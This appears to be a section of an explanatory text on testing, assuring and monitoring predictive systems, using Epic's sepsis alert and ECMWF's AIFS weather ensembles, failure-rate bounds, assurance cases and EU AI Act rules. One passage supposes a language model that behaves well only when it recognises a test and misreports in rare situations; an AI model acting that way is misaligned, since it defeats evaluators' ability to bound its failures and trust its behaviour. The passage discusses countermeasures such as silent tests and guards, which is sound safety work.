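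Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, first tested the new version without showing its scores to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software scored patients in 198,494 visits over almost six months. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases under the definition used in its training, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The hospitals could decide whether so many false alarms were acceptable before doctors received any.

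Few others seem to have waited. In August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, though nobody had yet published a multi-centre test of it. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version, four years after the Michigan study.

### ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long produced probabilities by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 17 of 51 forecasts show rain in Paris on Thursday, the probability of rain is 1/3. In July 2025 ECMWF added a machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, which runs alongside the physics-based one.

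Earlier weather networks learned by minimising squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 10 degrees if a cold front arrives and 20 if it doesn't, with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 15, which won't happen. AIFS ENS instead learned from a version of the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for quantities such as temperature:

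penalty = (average distance from the members to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members)

The second average covers every ordered pair of members, including each member paired with itself. When the outcome is 10 and two members both forecast 15, the penalty is 5 − 0 = 5. If one member forecasts 10 and the other 20, the penalty is 5 − ½ × 5 = 2.5. Both penalties are the same when the outcome is 20, so the ensemble that represents both possibilities has the lower penalty in either case.

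Small ensembles bias this score, and the training used only two members at a time. A "fair" version removes the bias by averaging only over pairs of different members. But if one of the two members exactly matches the outcome, the other can forecast anything without penalty. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) prevented this with a blend of 95% fair score and 5% ordinary score.

ECMWF trained its new ensemble with a proper score, but still tested the forecasts before making the system operational. It ran the ensemble in real time during a test phase and compared it with the physics-based ensemble over the year from March 2024, after the training data ended. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports the results. Upper-air scores improved by up to 25%, and temperature forecasts near the ground were better at every lead time. But the new ensemble was worse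 for wind speed near the ground and for temperature at one of the highest levels tested. In many upper-air forecasts, its members were spread too widely for the size of its errors, which tends to make probabilities underconfident. It also underpredicted the rain from a storm in the Alps by more than the physics-based ensemble did.

A forecaster could use this record to decide when to trust which system. But ECMWF had a much easier task than a hospital would. It learns within days what the weather did, and its forecasts don't change the weather, whereas a sepsis alert changes the treatment. ECMWF's example shows that gathering evidence before deployment is practical in at least one demanding field, but it doesn't show that every field can do so as easily.

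### How many tests a claim needs

The amount of testing depends on how rare the claimed failures are. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level, we set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

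| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,000 |

Supporting a claim that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3.0 million trials if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does. The trials must also be independent and come from the same source as the cases the system will handle in use. Three million prompts made by rewording 1,000 questions could provide little more evidence than the original 1,000.

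Testing alone cannot show that the most dangerous systems are safe enough to deploy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a critical system in an airliner must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is around 115,000 years, so 1,000 copies would have to run for more than a century to accumulate that much testing. They add that after n hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about one half. Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same answer.

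### Assurance cases

Airliners do get certified, because engineers can add other evidence to the tests. They set it out in an assurance case, a structured argument in which a main claim depends on smaller claims, and each of these depends on still smaller ones or on evidence. A hospital's case for a sepsis alert might have the main claim "A patient who triggers an alert here has at least a 10% risk of sepsis", supported as follows:

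| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The labels match what our doctors mean by sepsis | Doctors review a sample of records |
| The software never sends an alert without a blood count | A formal proof about the alerting code |
| At least 10% of flagged patients have sepsis | A silent test on local patients |
| This remains true | Regular checks, with a rule for switching the alerts off |

Each kind of evidence covers something the others can't. A proof covers every possible input to the alerting code, but it can't establish that the labels are right. The silent test measures a frequency, and about 1,000 alerts would be enough to estimate a rate of 12% to within 2 percentage points. But the result applies only to the period of the test, so the hospital also needs the regular checks.

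Understanding a system's design can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that n hours without failure then make another 10n likely. The chance of those further 10n hours without failure is about 96% on the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. But it was already at least 95% before the test, so nearly all the assurance comes from the engineers' confidence in the design. If that confidence is misplaced, the calculation is of little use.

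This is a serious problem for AI because nobody understands a trained network as well as engineers understand a flight controller. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to put as little trust in the network as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that block dangerous actions. But a guard on a self-driving car may itself need a neural network to see the road. Scientist AI's theorem instead bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but nobody can yet calculate the bound.

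### Can anyone sample the conditions of use?

A test can't include conditions that nobody has met. Record-breaking heat looks like a clear example, since weather networks learn from a few decades of data. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI models predicted record heat, cold and wind worse than a physics-based model did. It also cites an earlier study in which AI models did marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind.

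More recent work favours the AI models, provided that they forecast probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that such models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in every region and at every lead time they considered. They attribute many of the earlier results to comparing single forecasts that were aimed at different quantities. *Beyond the record* (2026) also finds an advantage beyond local historical records for most variables and lead times. A system can therefore be reliable outside the range of its past data, but researchers had to test for this.

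Routine maintenance triggered the failure that did surprise ECMWF. In February 2025, after more than a year of public trials, it put AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, into operation. The forecasts then began to show small blobs of rain at the same places day after day, including one in the English Fens, sometimes under clear skies. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* puts most of them at 1 or 2 mm a day, but some reached 25 mm. The network had learned a false connection between soil moisture and rain, which did no visible harm until an upgrade to the physics-based system changed the soil-moisture values the network received. ECMWF retrained the network with soil moisture counting for a hundredth as much, and the blobs disappeared.

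This supports the objection, since long trials hadn't revealed the fault. But ECMWF was better prepared for the next upgrade. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that ECMWF ran the existing AIFS models on trial data from the upgraded system and found that temperature errors rose by up to 20%. It then retrained the models with some of the new data and launched both upgrades together in May 2026. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that this removed much of the problem but left worse temperature forecasts in the Arctic, probably because only five months of the new data were available. The testing covered a change that ECMWF knew was coming, though it couldn't cover every future condition.

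### Could a system behave differently under test?

The 3/n bound assumes that the system behaves the same in testing and in use. A logistic regression that receives the same patient data in both cannot tell them apart, but a language model might, because test questions often look different from real requests. If the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, three million successes in testing would give no bound on its failure rate in use.

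A silent test on live cases removes many of the clues that the model is being tested, since it receives real inputs and the only difference is where its answers go. This works less well for an agent, which can see whether its actions have any effect. Developers can also compare the model's answers to test questions with its answers to real requests of the same kind. A model that misreports only in rare situations could pass both checks, so its assurance case needs evidence that doesn't depend on its good behaviour, such as evidence that a guard limits what it can do.

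### The cost of waiting

Waiting for evidence can do harm too. Epic's second version was better than the first at every threshold and in all four health systems, but the multi-centre results appeared more than three years after its release. Hospitals that waited for those results would have spent those years with a worse model or no alert at all. Hospitals should compare a model with what doctors would do otherwise, not with a perfect system.

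Whether to test an alert before deploying it depends partly on how likely it is to be bad and how long a bad one would go unnoticed. As an invented example, suppose a test takes six months and is always right. A good alert would prevent 10 deaths in that time. A bad one would cause 5 deaths every six months and go unnoticed for three years, causing 30 in all. If q is the probability that the alert is bad, testing first saves 30q lives on average and loses 10(1 − q), so it is better when q is above 1/4. If monitoring would expose a bad alert within six months, testing first saves only 5q lives and is better only when q is above 2/3.

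Strong monitoring can therefore justify an earlier release when the harm is gradual and reversible, but not when the first failure might be a catastrophe. In the sepsis case, the figures are unknown because the validation studies weren't designed to measure deaths. But a local silent test takes only months, and at Michigan the first model's errors were large enough for such a test to expose them.

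### Staged release, deferral and monitoring

A compromise is to release the system in stages. After n cases without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so we expect at most about three failures in the next n cases. This limit stays at three if every stage is as large as all the earlier ones together, but it rises to 30 if a stage is ten times as large. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same approach for conventional systems with strong prior assurance. If such a system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and each year's experience is then evidence for the next.

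Similarly, ECMWF let users examine its test data before the second version of the ensemble replaced the first, and the physics-based ensemble remains available. Keeping the old system avoids the problem the hospitals had when they couldn't turn off their alerts to test them.

Deferral reduces the harm in cases the evidence doesn't cover. For example, Epic advises disregarding scores in the first hour without a blood count. A system can also defer when its probability is below the threshold set by the losses, but that rule fails if the system is confidently wrong. The designer should therefore define the inputs on which the system must always defer.

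Monitoring looks for drift, a gradual or sudden change in how well the system works. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of their silent test and found no drift. But even a large change can be hard to detect in small weekly samples. Suppose a hospital has 100 alerts a week, of which 12 are normally right. If the true rate halves, a typical week will have six correct alerts, but even without drift, about one week in 27 would have six or fewer by chance. A total of 24 over four weeks, instead of the expected 48, would be clear evidence of a decline.

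Outcomes can also mislead. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert then looks false. Monitoring the inputs avoids this problem and gives an earlier warning. A check for unusual soil-moisture values, for instance, might have caught ECMWF's problem before any false rain appeared in the forecasts. But monitoring inputs can't show whether a change in them matters, so someone still has to compare forecasts with outcomes.

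### What the rules require

Aviation rules are the closest precedent for the full argument, because manufacturers must show before certification that no catastrophic failure is expected during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires part of what this section recommends for the systems it classes as high-risk, including some that help decide who gets a job, a loan or emergency care. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, and the organisations that use them have their own monitoring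 duties.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The Act sets no general figure for accuracy and doesn't specifically require calibration, so the provider of a triage system could apparently declare a high AUROC and nothing else.
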